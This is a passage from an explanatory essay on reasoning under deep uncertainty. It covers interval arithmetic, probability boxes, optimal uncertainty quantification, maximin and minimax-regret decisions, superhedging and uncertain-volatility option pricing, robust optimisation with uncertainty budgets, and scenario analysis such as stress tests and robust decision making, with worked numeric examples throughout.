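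Not every formula can be rearranged this way. Kreinovich's *How to Fuse Interval and Probabilistic Uncertainty* demonstrates other remedies using the formula x(1 − x) for x between 0 and 1. The true range is 0 to 0.25, but the basic rules give 0 to 1.

The first remedy is to check the slope. If it never changes sign, the extreme values are at the two ends, so the program only has to evaluate the formula there. This doesn't work for x(1 − x), because its slope, 1 − 2x, changes sign as it runs from 1 down to −1. Another remedy, the centred form, starts from the value at the midpoint, 0.25, and adds the range of the slope multiplied by the possible distance from the midpoint. That gives 0.25 + [−1, 1] × [−0.5, 0.5], or −0.25 to 0.75. This range is as wide as 0 to 1, but both are guaranteed to contain every value of the formula, so the values must lie in the overlap, between 0 and 0.75. The centred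 form works much better on narrow intervals, because its error shrinks with the square of the width.

The last remedy is to split the interval at 0.5. Between 0 and 0.5 the slope is never negative, so the formula rises from 0 to 0.25. Between 0.5 and 1 it falls back to 0. Together the two halves give the exact range, 0 to 0.25.

Splitting each of 20 uncertain inputs in half produces more than a million combinations to check, and no known method finds the tightest bounds quickly for every formula. Evaluating a formula only at the ends of each interval is faster but can miss the values in between. For x(1 − x) with x between 0 and 1, both ends give zero. Random sampling finds values in between but almost always misses the extremes. Ferson, Joslyn and colleagues, in *Summary from the epistemic uncertainty workshop*, found both errors among answers to a set of challenge problems from Sandia.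 Repeated variables make interval arithmetic overstate the uncertainty, while these shortcuts understate it, which is usually the worse mistake in a safety calculation.

### Ten parts in a row

If a machine contains ten parts placed end to end, and each may be up to 0.1 mm longer or shorter than its nominal length, interval addition gives a total error of up to 1.0 mm either way. Many engineers would instead take the square root of the sum of the squares, √(10 × 0.1²), which gives about ±0.32 mm. The worst case grows in proportion to the number of parts, while the root-sum-square figure grows with the square root of that number, so with 100 parts they would be ±10 mm and ±1 mm.

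The smaller figure relies on long parts and short parts cancelling out. It assumes that the errors are independent, that they centre on the nominal length, and that the tolerance is the same multiple of the standard deviation for each part as for the whole. Suppose each part's error is normal and 0.1 mm is three standard deviations. Then 0.316 mm is three standard deviations of the total, and about 1 machine in 370 falls outside it. Other kinds of parts give very different results:

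| The errors in the ten parts | Share of machines outside ±0.316 mm |
|---|---|
| Independent and normal, with 0.1 mm equal to three standard deviations | 0.3% |
| Independent and uniform between −0.1 and +0.1 mm | 8% |
| Independent, and always either −0.1 or +0.1 mm with equal probability | 34% |
| Normal as in the first row, but identical in all ten parts | 34% |
| Independent and normal, centred on +0.05 mm, with a standard deviation of 0.017 mm | More than 99.9% |

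The case in the third row could happen if a supplier sorted the parts and sold the most accurate ones to another customer. The case in the last row could happen if a cutting tool wore down. In all five cases nearly every part is within its tolerance, so the supplier has met the contract.

To guarantee a total within ±0.32 mm, the supplier would have to hold each part to ±0.032 mm, and the buyer would pay for more precise machining on every unit. The root-sum-square rule allows cheaper parts, but someone else may have to pay for the misfits. If the factory measures each machine before shipping, it pays for some rejects. If a misfit appears only after months of use, the customer pays, without having agreed to the rule's assumptions. The later a misfit would be discovered, the more evidence I would want for those assumptions.

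Worst-case design can also sacrifice a lot of performance. Kreinovich reports that chip designers who assumed the worst value of every factor estimated clock times 30% above those observed, so manufacturers set the clocks slower than necessary. The estimates were too high because the factors were mostly independent and their worst values rarely coincided.

### Why a uniform distribution is not an interval

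Someone who knows only the limits of a quantity might give it a uniform distribution and carry on with probability theory. Ferson and Siegrist describe a poll on Riskanal, an e-mail list for risk analysts. The question was what we can say about A + B if A is between 2 and 4 and B is between 3 and 5. Half of the respondents added the intervals and answered 5 to 9. The other half gave A and B uniform distributions and got a triangular distribution that peaks at 7, with 70% of the probability between 6.1 and 7.9.

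Under the second answer, the chance that the sum is below 5.01 is 1 in 80,000, so anyone who believes that answer should be willing to bet heavily against such a sum. But nothing in the question suggests that A is not exactly 2 and B exactly 3. Ferson and Siegrist conclude that only the interval is right, at least for practical risk analysis, because the triangular distribution implies knowledge that nobody has.

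The problem gets worse with more unknowns. If the ten parts have independent, uniform errors, there is a 95% probability that the total error is within 0.36 mm, or 36% of the worst case. With 100 parts it is within 1.13 mm, or 11% of the worst case, although the engineer knows no more about any single part than before. Ferson asks, "Where does this surety come from?" when making the same point with an increasing number of uniform distributions.

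Most of the narrowing comes from assuming that the errors are independent. If they are, they tend to cancel, and the narrowing is justified. But an engineer who knows only the limits doesn't know that the errors are independent.

A uniform distribution also depends on how one describes the quantity. If a resistance is uniform between 1 and 2 ohms, it has a 50% chance of being below 1.5 ohms. An engineer could equally describe the component by its conductance, which is one divided by the resistance and lies between 0.5 and 1 siemens. If the conductance is uniform, the chance that the resistance is below 1.5 ohms is 67%. The intervals themselves are equivalent, since 1 to 2 ohms and 0.5 to 1 siemens allow the same resistances.

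### Does anyone ever know only a range?

In comments that Ferson and colleagues quote in the workshop summary, the statistician Anthony O'Hagan denied that anyone in a real situation knows only that a quantity lies in an interval. He called Sandia's examples "non-problems". O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) argued that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty and that the examples did not resemble the information experts can realistically provide. A real engineer would know what A represented and would probably have some idea whether 2 was as plausible as 3.

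The workshop summary replies with four kinds of case:

- An inspector finds a component working in March and broken in June. It failed at some point in between.
- A digital instrument shows 12.64. The reading before rounding was between 12.635 and 12.645.
- A chemical laboratory reports that a contaminant is below its detection limit. The concentration is between zero and that limit.
- Nobody has studied a quantity at all, but physics limits it. For example, a share of a mixture must be between 0 and 100%.

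These are good examples of measurements that supply only a range. But the person reading the measurement usually knows more than the range. If components of this type wear out, the one that broke between March and June more probably failed late in the period than early. For a new design with no record of similar components, the engineer may know only the range. The instrument reading is the clearest of the four cases, but a rounding error of half a unit in the last digit rarely matters. The detection limit matters more. Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues say analysts commonly replace a result below the limit with half the limit, a practice most theorists reject.

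The dispute is partly about how hard to press people for more information. Ferson and Joslyn's summary describes analysts who hear an engineer say "I don't know" and insist that the engineer knows more than that. Sometimes they are right, and careful questioning recovers useful knowledge, but sometimes the engineer makes up a number to be helpful.

Intervals also have a weakness that doesn't depend on O'Hagan's view of probability. At the workshop, the risk analyst Vicki Bier doubted that the limits people give always contain every possible value. Someone too uncertain to say which values are likely may also be too uncertain to name a firm maximum, and the guarantee depends on that maximum.

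Oakley and O'Hagan (2007) also concede that the few statements an expert makes do not determine a unique probability distribution. The usual practice of fitting a convenient family of curves forces the expert's beliefs into that shape. Oakley and O'Hagan still treat the remaining imprecision with Bayesian methods, while Ferson would carry the whole set of possible distributions through the calculation.

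The claim that only probability is logical usually depends on assuming that a rational person can always say which of two events is more likely, or that they are equally likely. Ferson and Siegrist drop this assumption. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a part fails. A cautious engineer might buy it at 20 cents or less, sell it at 50 cents or more, and refuse to trade in between. The engineer's lower and upper probabilities of failure are then 0.2 and 0.5, and no series of bets on these terms would make them certain to lose. Raices Cruz, Troffaes and Sahlin, in *A suggestion for the quantification of precise and bounded probability*, apply a similar compromise to scientific assessments, where experts could give either a single probability or bounds on one.

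### Probability boxes

In most projects the engineer knows more than a range but less than a full distribution. Ferson calls the fault of probability theory in this situation "lying", because its results imply more than the engineer knows, and the fault of interval analysis "cowardice", because its results imply less. A probability box is meant to avoid both faults.

Suppose cable strengths follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 kN and a mean somewhere between 96 and 104 kN. The chance that a cable breaks below 80 kN is 5.5% if the mean is 96 and 0.8% if it is 104. These are the upper and lower bounds of the probability box at 80 kN, and every other load has its own pair. If the standard deviation is also uncertain, between 8 and 12 kN, the range at 80 kN widens to between 0.1% and about 9%. If the engineer took the limits on the mean from a 95% confidence interval,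 the box is only as reliable as that interval.

Engineers can build probability boxes without knowing the shape of the distribution. They can use a minimum, maximum and mean, for example, or build a box that contains several candidate distributions when they can't tell which is right. Arithmetic on boxes has the same guarantee as interval arithmetic. If the input boxes contain the true distributions, the output box contains the true distribution of the result.

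Boxes can also show how much an assumption of independence matters. Ferson and Siegrist add two quantities, X and Y, each uniform between 1 and 25. If they are independent, the chance that the sum is below 10 is about 5%. If the analyst assumes nothing about how they are related, the chance could be anything from zero to one third. It reaches one third if X and Y are always in their lowest third together and, within that third, one is high whenever the other is low, so that the sum stays just under 10. Trying different correlation coefficients may not reveal this full range. Even knowing that the correlation is exactly zero barely narrows the bounds.

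Ferson's slides include an assessment of hunters in Massachusetts and Connecticut who ate waterfowl contaminated with PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. The analysts had limited data on how often the hunters ate the birds, how much they ate and how contaminated the meat was. As a multiple of the tolerable dose, the hunters' average dose was between 3.8 and 31, and the 95th percentile was between 3.5 and 384. The second range is very wide, but a regulator who only needs to know whether the average dose is too high can conclude that it is, because even the lowest possible average is nearly four times the tolerable dose. That conclusion depends on treating some inputs as exact, including the average number of meals, which came from only 23 people.

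Critics often object that such bounds are too wide to be useful. Ferson answers that anyone with more information should include it, and that without it a narrower answer would mislead the reader. I think this is the honest position, but it doesn't help someone who has to choose a design now and finds that the bounds don't rule any out.

Software has made these calculations much easier. *Imprecise uncertainty management with uncertain numbers to facilitate trustworthy computations* (Chen and Ferson, 2025) presents pyuncertainnumber, an open-source Python library that handles intervals, distributions and probability boxes in the same calculation. Users can enter whatever they know, such as a minimum of 0, a maximum of 2, a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25, and the library builds a probability box from it. By default, it assumes nothing about how the inputs depend on one another, whereas most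 probabilistic software assumes they are independent.

### The tightest bounds the information allows

An engineer who has to certify a design usually cares about one threshold rather than a whole distribution. In *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification*, Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues (2018) use optimisation to find the highest and lowest probabilities of failure across every input distribution and system response that fits what the engineer knows. No method can get tighter bounds from the same information without adding assumptions. The engineer can certify the design if the highest probability is acceptable, and must reject it if the lowest is too high. Otherwise the information is insufficient to decide.

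They explain the idea with modelling clay on a seesaw, which also works for Chen and Ferson's quantity between 0 and 2. Suppose the system fails if the quantity reaches 1.8. The clay stands for probability, and the seesaw has to balance at the mean, which is 1. The share of clay at or beyond 1.8 is largest when that clay sits exactly at 1.8, where it has the least leverage, and the rest sits at 0, where it has the most. The share p at 1.8 satisfies 1.8p = 1, so p is about 56%. That arrangement has a variance of 0.8, so an engineer who knows the variance is 0.25 can rule it out.

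| What the engineer knows | Highest possible probability of failure |
|---|---|
| The quantity is between 0 and 2 | 100% |
| Its mean is also 1 | 56% |
| Its variance is also 0.25 | 28% |
| Its distribution is also roughly normal | About 5% |

The last step relies on knowing the shape of the distribution, which often has the least evidence behind it. If only a range is known, the highest possible expected value is the upper limit, so interval arithmetic also gives a worst-case expectation.

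Owhadi and colleagues apply the method to steel balls fired at steel plates, where failure means that the ball does not go through. The engineer knows the ranges of plate thickness, impact angle and speed, that these inputs are independent, and that the average hole area is between 5.5 and 7.5 mm². If the only other information is how much each input can change the hole area, a standard inequality limits the failure probability to 66.4%, while the optimal bound from the same facts is 43.7%. If the engineer knows the formula for the hole area, the bound falls to 37.9%, although this figure comes from a numerical search rather than a proof.

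In the worst case behind the 37.9% bound, all balls hit the plate head-on at 2.289 km/s, the speed at which they only just fail to pierce the thickest plate. The plate has the maximum thickness 37.9% of the time and the minimum thickness the rest of the time. Better information about thickness would therefore probably lower the bound, while narrowing the range of speeds or reducing the maximum angle would not. This can help an engineer decide what to measure next. But 37.9% is far too high to certify safety. Owhadi and colleagues mention that aviation allows a catastrophic failure probability of one in a billion per flight hour.

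More detailed information about the inputs can make the bounds much tighter. Jin and Sun (2025), in *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification under General Moment Constraints on Input Subdomains*, divide each input's range into slices and use statistics for each slice. In one example, a steel ball hits a magnesium plate, and the design fails if the back of the plate bulges by 0.93 cm or more. Ten inputs are uncertain, and the reference probability of failure is 1.34%. If the engineer knows only the ranges of the inputs, the bounds on that probability are 0 and 100%. If the engineer also knows the probability, mean and second moment (the average of the square) in each of eight slices per input, the bounds are 1.31% and 1.36%.

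That last case requires 240 statistics, which few engineers would have. Jin and Sun calculated them from distributions they had chosen, so the example tests the mathematics, not whether engineers could get the data. It also assumes that all ten inputs are independent. The calculation used random sampling, with a neural network replacing the full impact simulation, which took about 11 minutes per run. The network was very accurate in tests, but bounds calculated this way lack the strict guarantee of interval arithmetic.

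Rare failures are harder to bound. For a roof truss with a failure probability of about 1 in 2 million, Jin and Sun's best upper bound was about 1 in 12,000, and the lower bound never rose above zero. An engineer could not use these bounds to show that the probability was below 1 in 100,000, even though it was about 20 times lower than that. Jin and Sun attribute the gap mainly to using detailed statistics for only four of the eight inputs, which they did to save computing time.

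## What does a worst-case hedge protect against?

Engineers still have to choose a design when their bounds don't rule any out. Maximin lets them choose without probabilities by comparing only the worst outcomes of the options. A hedge is a position that offsets a possible loss, and a worst-case hedge is one chosen by maximin.

### Three rules and one table

Abraham Wald brought maximin into statistics around 1940. *Wald's mighty maximin*, a tutorial by Sniedovich, gives the example of a public facility that needs protection from natural disasters. There are five levels of protection, which cost from nothing to $12 million. The table adds the cost of each level to the damage it would fail to prevent in each of five scenarios, in millions of dollars. The last three columns apply three decision rules, and the average gives each scenario a probability of 20%.

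| Protection | Scenario 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Worst cost | Average cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 16 | 16 | 6.4 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 15 | 15 | 6.0 | 3 |
| Medium | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 14 | 14 | 6.2 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 13 | 13 | 7.4 | 6 |
| Very high | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12.0 | 12 |

A planner who follows maximin builds the very high level, because its worst cost is the lowest. (When the numbers are costs, many writers call the rule minimax.)

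A planner who minimises expected cost needs probabilities. If all five scenarios are equally likely, the low level is cheapest on average. The very high level is cheapest on average only if the fifth scenario's probability is above six in seven (about 86%). Below that, the high level is cheaper on average than the very high level, because it costs 6 in the first four scenarios and 13 in the fifth.

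The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a third rule, minimax regret, in 1951. It chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the extra cost of an option compared with the cheapest option in the same scenario. The very high level costs 12 in the first scenario, where going without protection costs nothing, so its regret there is 12. The low and medium levels tie for the smallest maximum regret, at 3.

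Regret depends on which options are on the list. If the planner removes the very high level, the low level's largest regret falls to 2 and the medium level's stays at 3. This breaks the tie, even though nobody using the rule would have built the very high level.

The economist Kenneth Arrow criticized maximin with a simple example. One action pays 100 or 0, depending on which of two hypotheses is true, and the other pays 1 in either case. Maximin selects the certain 1. Arrow found this unreasonable because nature, unlike an opponent in a game, has no motive to make the first action fail. Savage once had high hopes for the rule but later called it "an acknowledged failure" as a way of avoiding subjective opinions.

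The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, whom Sniedovich quotes, reply that the hostile opponent is only a device for working out how badly a decision could perform. That is a good defence of calculating worst cases, but as Sniedovich points out, it leaves open how to choose once they are known. Sniedovich regards maximin as an ad hoc recipe that its users have to justify, for example by showing that the worst case is what matters. If it is, the extra cost of the very high level is an insurance premium.

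### A hedge that covers every outcome

Financial firms use worst-case reasoning to price contracts. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike, on a set date. Suppose a bank that can borrow without interest sells a call with a strike of 100 on a share that now costs 100. On the set date the share will cost 120, 100 or 80, so the bank will owe the buyer 20 if the share rises and nothing otherwise.

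No mix of shares and cash matches all three payments. If the bank bought a whole share with a loan of 100, it would match the payments at 120 and 100 but lose 20 if the share fell to 80. The bank can instead hold a superhedge, a portfolio worth at least what it owes in every outcome. It buys half a share for 50 and borrows 40, at a net cost of 10.

| Share price at the end | Bank owes | Half a share minus the loan of 40 | Bank's result if it charged 10 | Bank's result if it charged 5 |
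|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 20 | 20 | 0 | −5 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | +10 | +5 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 |

No cheaper portfolio of shares and cash would work. Since 100 is halfway between 80 and 120, any portfolio of shares and cash costs the average of its values at those two prices. A superhedge must be worth at least 20 at the higher price and at least 0 at the lower one, so it costs at least 10.

The lower limit on the call's price is the most that a portfolio can cost if it never pays more than the call. If the share stays at 100, the call pays nothing and any portfolio is worth exactly what it cost, so such a portfolio can't cost more than 0. The call's price must lie strictly between 0 and 10, because at 10 the bank could not lose and would gain 10 if the share stayed at 100, while at 0 the buyer would get a chance of 20 for nothing. Traders call such a free chance of profit arbitrage.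 Kohn, in the lecture notes *Derivative Securities*, uses linear programming to find the limits for markets with any number of outcomes. The method uses only the list of possible outcomes, not their probabilities.

To get a single price, a modeller has to choose pricing probabilities, which are weights on the outcomes that make the expected share price equal to today's price. They need not be anyone's forecast. Here the rise and the fall must have the same weight q, which can be anything up to 0.5, and the call is worth 20q. A modeller who chooses 0.25 charges 5. The largest possible weight, 0.5, gives 10, the cost of the superhedge. Kohn shows that, in general, the cheapest superhedge costs as much as the highest price that any permitted pricing probabilities give.

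If the bank charges 5 and still holds half a share, it gains 5 when the share stays at 100 and loses 5 when it moves. No other number of shares would make its worst loss smaller. The bank breaks even on average only if the share stays at 100 half the time. A bank that charges 10 doesn't need that to break even, but it may lose the customer to the bank that charges 5.

### When the seller knows only a range for volatility

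Real shares can end at any price, and banks adjust their hedges many times before a contract expires. The hedge then depends mainly on volatility, the size of the share's typical movements, which traders state as an annual standard deviation of returns. In *Pricing and Hedging Derivative Securities in Markets with Uncertain Volatility*, Avellaneda, Levy and Paras assume only that volatility stays between a lower limit σmin and an upper limit σmax, and it may change at any time within this band.

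It might seem safe to price everything at the upper limit, but for some contracts a calm market is the dangerous one. Suppose the share in the example has two periods, and in each it rises by 20, stays put or falls by 20. The bank sells a contract that pays 20 if the share ends at 120 or higher. The bank can work backwards from the end:

- If the share is at 80 after the first period, it cannot reach 120, so the bank needs nothing.
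- If the share is at 100, the contract pays 20 after a rise and nothing otherwise, just like the call, so the bank needs 10.
- If the share is at 120, the bank needs 20, because the share may stay there.

Half a share minus a loan of 40 is worth exactly 0, 10 and 20 at these three prices, so the bank needs 10 at the start.

A bank that used the same pricing probability q in both periods would get a price of 40q − 60q², which is never more than 6.67. Trying every fixed level of volatility and charging the highest price would still leave the bank exposed, because the worst case changes with the share price. At 100 the bank is hurt if the share moves, and at 120 it is hurt if the share doesn't move.

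The general rule depends on the shape of the curve that relates the contract's worst-case price V to the share price x. Where the curve is convex (bends upwards), the average of its values at a slightly higher and a slightly lower share price is above its value in the middle. Movement then hurts the seller, who should assume the highest volatility. Where the curve is concave, the seller should assume the lowest. With an interest rate r, the equation is

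∂V/∂t + r(x ∂V/∂x − V) + ½σ²x² ∂²V/∂x² = 0,

where σ = σmax if ∂²V/∂x² is positive and σ = σmin if it is negative. With a single fixed σ, this is the Black–Scholes equation, the standard equation for pricing options. Avellaneda and colleagues call their version the Black–Scholes–Barenblatt equation. Nakajima, Kumon and colleagues (2010) connect it with the simple example above: in models with a finite list of moves per round, the cost of the cheapest superhedge converges to the solution of this equation as the number of rounds grows.

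The value of an ordinary call is convex in the share price, so its worst-case price is the Black–Scholes price at the upper limit of the volatility band. For a one-year call with a strike of 100 on a share at 100, with no interest and a volatility band from 10% to 30%, the seller's worst-case price is 11.92 and the lowest price consistent with the band is 3.99. A modeller certain that volatility would be 20% would charge 7.97.

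Abbas-Turki, Chassagneux and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods in the Uncertain Volatility Model*, set out why the seller is safe. The seller always holds a number of shares equal to the slope of the price curve. If the true volatility at some moment is s, then, ignoring interest, the seller's surplus grows at the rate

½x² × ∂²V/∂x² × (σ² − s²).

Where the curve is convex, σ is the upper limit, so the bracket cannot be negative. Where it is concave, the second derivative is negative and the bracket is negative or zero, so their product cannot be negative. The surplus therefore never shrinks while volatility stays in the band. If volatility is 20% all year and the share has no upward or downward trend, the seller of the call ends up with an average surplus of about 3.96.

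Worst-case prices of separate options can't simply be added. A bank that has sold a call and bought an identical one has no risk, but if it valued them separately, it would price the sold call at 11.92 and the bought one at 3.99, and set aside the difference of 7.93. The equation should therefore be solved for the whole portfolio at once. Avellaneda and Paras (1996), in *Managing the Volatility Risk of Portfolios of Derivative Securities*, also choose which traded options to add to the hedge, given their market prices. Suppose the bank has sold a one-year call with a strike of 105, whose worst-case price is 9.88. If the call with a strike of 100 trades at 7.97, the bank can buy it as a hedge, since it always pays at least as much. Adding traded options is the best reply to the complaint that worst-case hedging costs too much, but it works only if suitable options are for sale.

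### Contracts on many shares

Many contracts depend on several shares, and the seller is uncertain about their correlations as well as their volatilities. A contract on ten shares involves ten volatilities and 45 correlations. The seller cannot assume the worst value for each one separately, because some combinations are impossible. For example, three shares can't all have a correlation of −0.9 with one another. With two shares, the worst correlation is always at one end of its range, but the worst volatilities may fall between the ends of theirs.

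Abbas-Turki and colleagues use neural networks to search for the worst case. They work backwards from the contract's expiry, training one network to find the most damaging volatilities and correlations and another to estimate the contract's value. Training takes minutes on a single graphics processor.

The network can miss the most damaging scenario, which leads the seller to charge too little, because every permitted scenario gives a price at or below the true worst-case price. Dividing time into steps also lowers the price. *A posteriori error bounds for the Uncertain Volatility Model* (2026), by the same group, gives limits on both sides of the true worst-case price. The lower limit is the price under the volatilities that the approximate solution treats as worst. The upper limit is the highest price across all scenarios after adding a penalty to each, which is zero if the scenario matches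 those volatilities and positive otherwise. Since no penalty is negative, this limit cannot be below the true price, apart from numerical error in the calculation.

In the group's experiments, the gap between the limits depended strongly on how well the approximation reproduced the slope and especially the curvature of the price, which determine the hedge. An accurate price did not guarantee a narrow gap, so a bank that checked only its price could easily miss a wide one.

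### The price of robustness

Planners outside finance also have to weigh protection against its drawbacks. In robust optimisation, they look for the best plan that satisfies every constraint for all values of the uncertain quantities in a stated set. Goerigk and Schöbel (2015), in *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to work by Allen Soyster in 1973. They think full protection makes sense for a bridge, an aircraft or a nuclear plant, but not for a train timetable. Trains could only keep to a timetable whatever went wrong if it had buffers so long that nobody would want to use it.

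Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim (2004) proposed a compromise in *The Price of Robustness*. The uncertain quantities in a constraint are unlikely to all take their worst values together, so the planner sets a budget of uncertainty, Γ, and protects the plan against any Γ of them being at their worst while the rest stay at their expected values. A budget of zero gives no protection, and a budget equal to the number of uncertain quantities gives Soyster's full protection.

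Take the engineer's 100 parts placed end to end, which need 10 mm of spare room in the worst case. With a budget of 30, the engineer leaves 3 mm, enough for any 30 parts to be 0.1 mm too long. Bertsimas and Sim prove a limit on the probability that a plan like this fails anyway. It assumes that the errors are independent and symmetrical around the expected value, but it does not require their exact distribution. A simple form of the limit is exp(−Γ²/2n), where n is the number of uncertain quantities, and for the 100 parts it gives 1.1%. A sharper form gives the figures in this table:

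| Budget Γ | Spare room | Highest probability that the parts don't fit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 mm | 18% |
| 20 | 2 mm | 2.8% |
| 30 | 3 mm | 0.18% |
| 100 | 10 mm | 0 |

The root-sum-square rule, which relies on the shape of the distribution, allows 1 mm of total error. An engineer who doesn't know that shape has to allow roughly 2 mm more. But if a worn tool makes each of the 100 parts 0.05 mm too long, the total error is 5 mm, and the parts don't fit even with a budget of 30.

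Bertsimas and Sim give the example of choosing among 200 items of different values under a weight limit, where each item may weigh up to 10% more or less than stated. Full protection lowers the value of the chosen items by about 5.5%. With a budget of about 37, the value falls by only 1.54%, and the probability of exceeding the weight limit is at most 0.57%. They call this loss of value the price of robustness. The loss was modest partly because the weights varied by only 10% and deviations tended to cancel across the many items.

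Goerigk and Schöbel describe other ways to hedge while giving up less performance. Some decisions can wait until the planner knows more, so only the early ones need to be robust. A railway can also set a minimum standard for how well its timetable works on normal days and choose the most reliable timetable that meets it, or plan in advance how to repair the timetable after a disruption.

The statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann suggested a simpler compromise in 1952, which Sniedovich quotes. The planner sets a limit slightly above the lowest achievable worst-case cost, then picks the option with the lowest average cost within that limit. In the disaster example, a planner who tolerates a worst cost of 13 instead of 12 can build the high level of protection, which lowers the average cost from 12 to 7.4 if the scenarios are equally likely. The planner needs probabilities again to calculate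 the average, but a rough guess at them is less dangerous once the options with the worst outcomes are ruled out.

### Choosing the set, and what lies outside it

A modeller using worst-case methods must still decide which outcomes to include, and the result can depend heavily on that choice. Avellaneda and colleagues suggest taking the volatility band from the extreme values implied by traded option prices, or from past peaks and lows, and say the band can be viewed as a confidence interval for future volatility. The seller therefore avoids assigning a probability to each volatility but still relies on a statistical estimate of the extremes, where data are scarcest. Raising the upper limit from 30% to 40% increases the worst-case price of the one-year call from 11.92 to 15.85. A seller who used 30% would lose 3.93 on average if volatility turned out to be 40%.

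Sniedovich similarly criticizes analysts who look for the worst case only in a small region around their best estimate. If they are deeply uncertain, they have no obvious reason to trust that estimate or to ignore everything outside the region. Such an analysis can show that a plan tolerates small errors in the estimate, but not that it tolerates large ones.

The superhedge is exposed in the same way. If the share jumped to 150, which was not on the list, the bank would owe 50 and its half share minus the loan would be worth only 35. Constant trading doesn't solve this, because a price can jump overnight, before the bank can adjust its hedge.

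A hedge that assumes nothing about the share price is usually far too expensive. Because the share could rise without limit or fall to zero, the only safe hedge made of shares and cash is a whole share, which costs 100 instead of 10. *Robust Pricing and Hedging of American Options in Continuous Time* (2025) notes that without modelling assumptions, the range of arbitrage-free prices can be "impractically large".

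Traded options can again reduce the cost. At share prices above 120, the bank's superhedge falls short by half the excess over 120, and below 80 it falls short by half the distance below 80. The bank can cover every possible share price by adding half a call with a strike of 120 and half a put, an option to sell, with a strike of 80. If the contract runs for a year and the market prices these options at a volatility of 20%, they add about 1.67 to the cost of 10.

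*Robust Hedging of path-dependent options using a min-max algorithm* (2025) applies this idea to contracts whose payment depends on the share's path, such as its average price over the year. The method minimises the error of a portfolio of ordinary options under the worst scenarios. In a test on one such contract, as few as six options reduced the error considerably. The option prices in the test came from a Black–Scholes model, so it does not show how the hedge would perform with real prices and trading costs. A hedge made of bought options also protects the bank only if the firms that sold them can pay, and the event that makes the bank need the money may also bankrupt those firms.

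## What can scenario analysis do without probabilities?

A bank that hedges by buying options needs to know how much it would lose if the firms that sold them failed during a market crash. It probably has too little data to give that event a probability, but it can describe the event and work out the loss. This is a simple scenario analysis. Strategists, bank supervisors and policy analysts all use the term, but for quite different things.

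### Stories, stress tests and computer searches

In scenario planning, strategists write stories about the future. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) traces the practice to the 1950s, when government agencies in the United States and France began using it for policies whose effects would last decades. At the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Herman Kahn wrote accounts of how a nuclear war might start and unfold, so that planners would think through steps they preferred to ignore. The oil company Shell adopted scenarios in the late 1960s, and Pierre Wack, who led the work there, wanted managers to notice what they took for granted, such as a steady supply of cheap oil. Shell's response to the 1973 oil crisis made the method famous, and by 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000 companies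 reported using it.

In the most common version of scenario analysis, a team picks the two uncertain forces that matter most to its plans and combines them. A parts manufacturer might choose energy prices (high or low) and demand (growing or shrinking), which makes four combinations. The team writes a story about how each one came about and asks how its plans would do in it. A plan that does acceptably in all four is robust. If a plan does well in only two, the team looks for early signs of which scenario is developing.

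One company's success in one crisis is weak evidence that the method works. Phadnis and colleagues also cite a study that linked scenario planning with faster growth and higher profits, but successful firms may be more likely to use it.

Bank supervisors use scenarios as stress tests. The supervisor specifies one severe scenario in numbers and applies it to every bank. In the US Federal Reserve's main scenario for 2025, unemployment rose to 10%, house prices fell by 33% and commercial property prices fell by 30%. The Federal Reserve used models to project each bank's income, losses and capital over nine quarters. Across 22 banks, projected losses came to almost $550 billion, and the main capital ratio (shareholders' capital as a share of assets weighted by risk) fell from 13.4% to a low of 11.6%, still above the 4.5% minimum.

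These results depend on how severe the scenario is. In the 2024 test the ratio fell by 2.8 percentage points rather than 1.8, but in that year's scenario house prices fell by 36% and commercial property prices by 40%, and the test covered 31 banks. The two results alone can't show whether the banks became safer.

Policy analysts at RAND, led by Robert Lempert, developed a method called robust decision making, which uses a computer to examine hundreds or thousands of futures. Rather than agree on the most likely future and find the best plan for it, they start with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails:

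1. Analysts and decision makers agree on the plan, the uncertain factors, a model and what counts as failure.
2. The analysts run the model for many combinations of the factors.
3. An algorithm searches for a simple description of the combinations in which the plan fails. Analysts call this step scenario discovery.
4. The analysts change the plan, run the model again and show the decision makers what each change gains and costs.

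A common algorithm for the third step starts with all the futures and repeatedly cuts a thin slice off the range of one factor, each time choosing the factor and slice that most raise the share of failures among the remaining futures. Suppose a plan fails in 100 of 500 futures. After several cuts, 90 futures might remain, 75 of them failures. If "low rainfall and high demand" describes those 90 futures, it would cover 75% of all the failures, and 83% of the futures that fit it would be failures. More cuts would raise the second figure but lower the first, so the analyst has to choose where to stop.

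The 83% depends on which futures the analyst chose to run, so it is not a probability of failure. An analyst who ran more of the mild futures within the same ranges would get a lower figure without learning anything about the climate.

In 2010, Lempert and David Groves published an analysis of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing region east of Los Angeles, partly from local groundwater and partly from imports. Its managers had a long-term plan but didn't know how climate change would affect it. The analysis found that the plan could lead to high costs if rainfall fell sharply, climate change cut imports more than expected, and less rain soaked into the groundwater basin. People could see that this combination was the one to worry about without agreeing on how likely it was.

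The analysts then tested changes to the plan. Letting the agency monitor its supplies and add measures when a shortage was coming removed 72% of the high-cost outcomes. A version that also expanded groundwater storage and water recycling sooner, and invested in efficiency and storm-water capture if shortages were projected, removed more than 80%. These figures are also shares of the tested futures, so they show that the new plans fail in fewer of those futures but don't measure how much the risk fell.

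### What scenarios do to people's judgement

Supporters of narrative scenarios often recommend them as a cure for overconfidence. In 1993 the decision researcher Paul Schoemaker reported two experiments on the ranges people give for uncertain quantities. According to Phadnis and colleagues, MBA students chose strategic issues they knew, estimated related quantities such as profit margins or market share, and gave wider ranges after working with scenarios.

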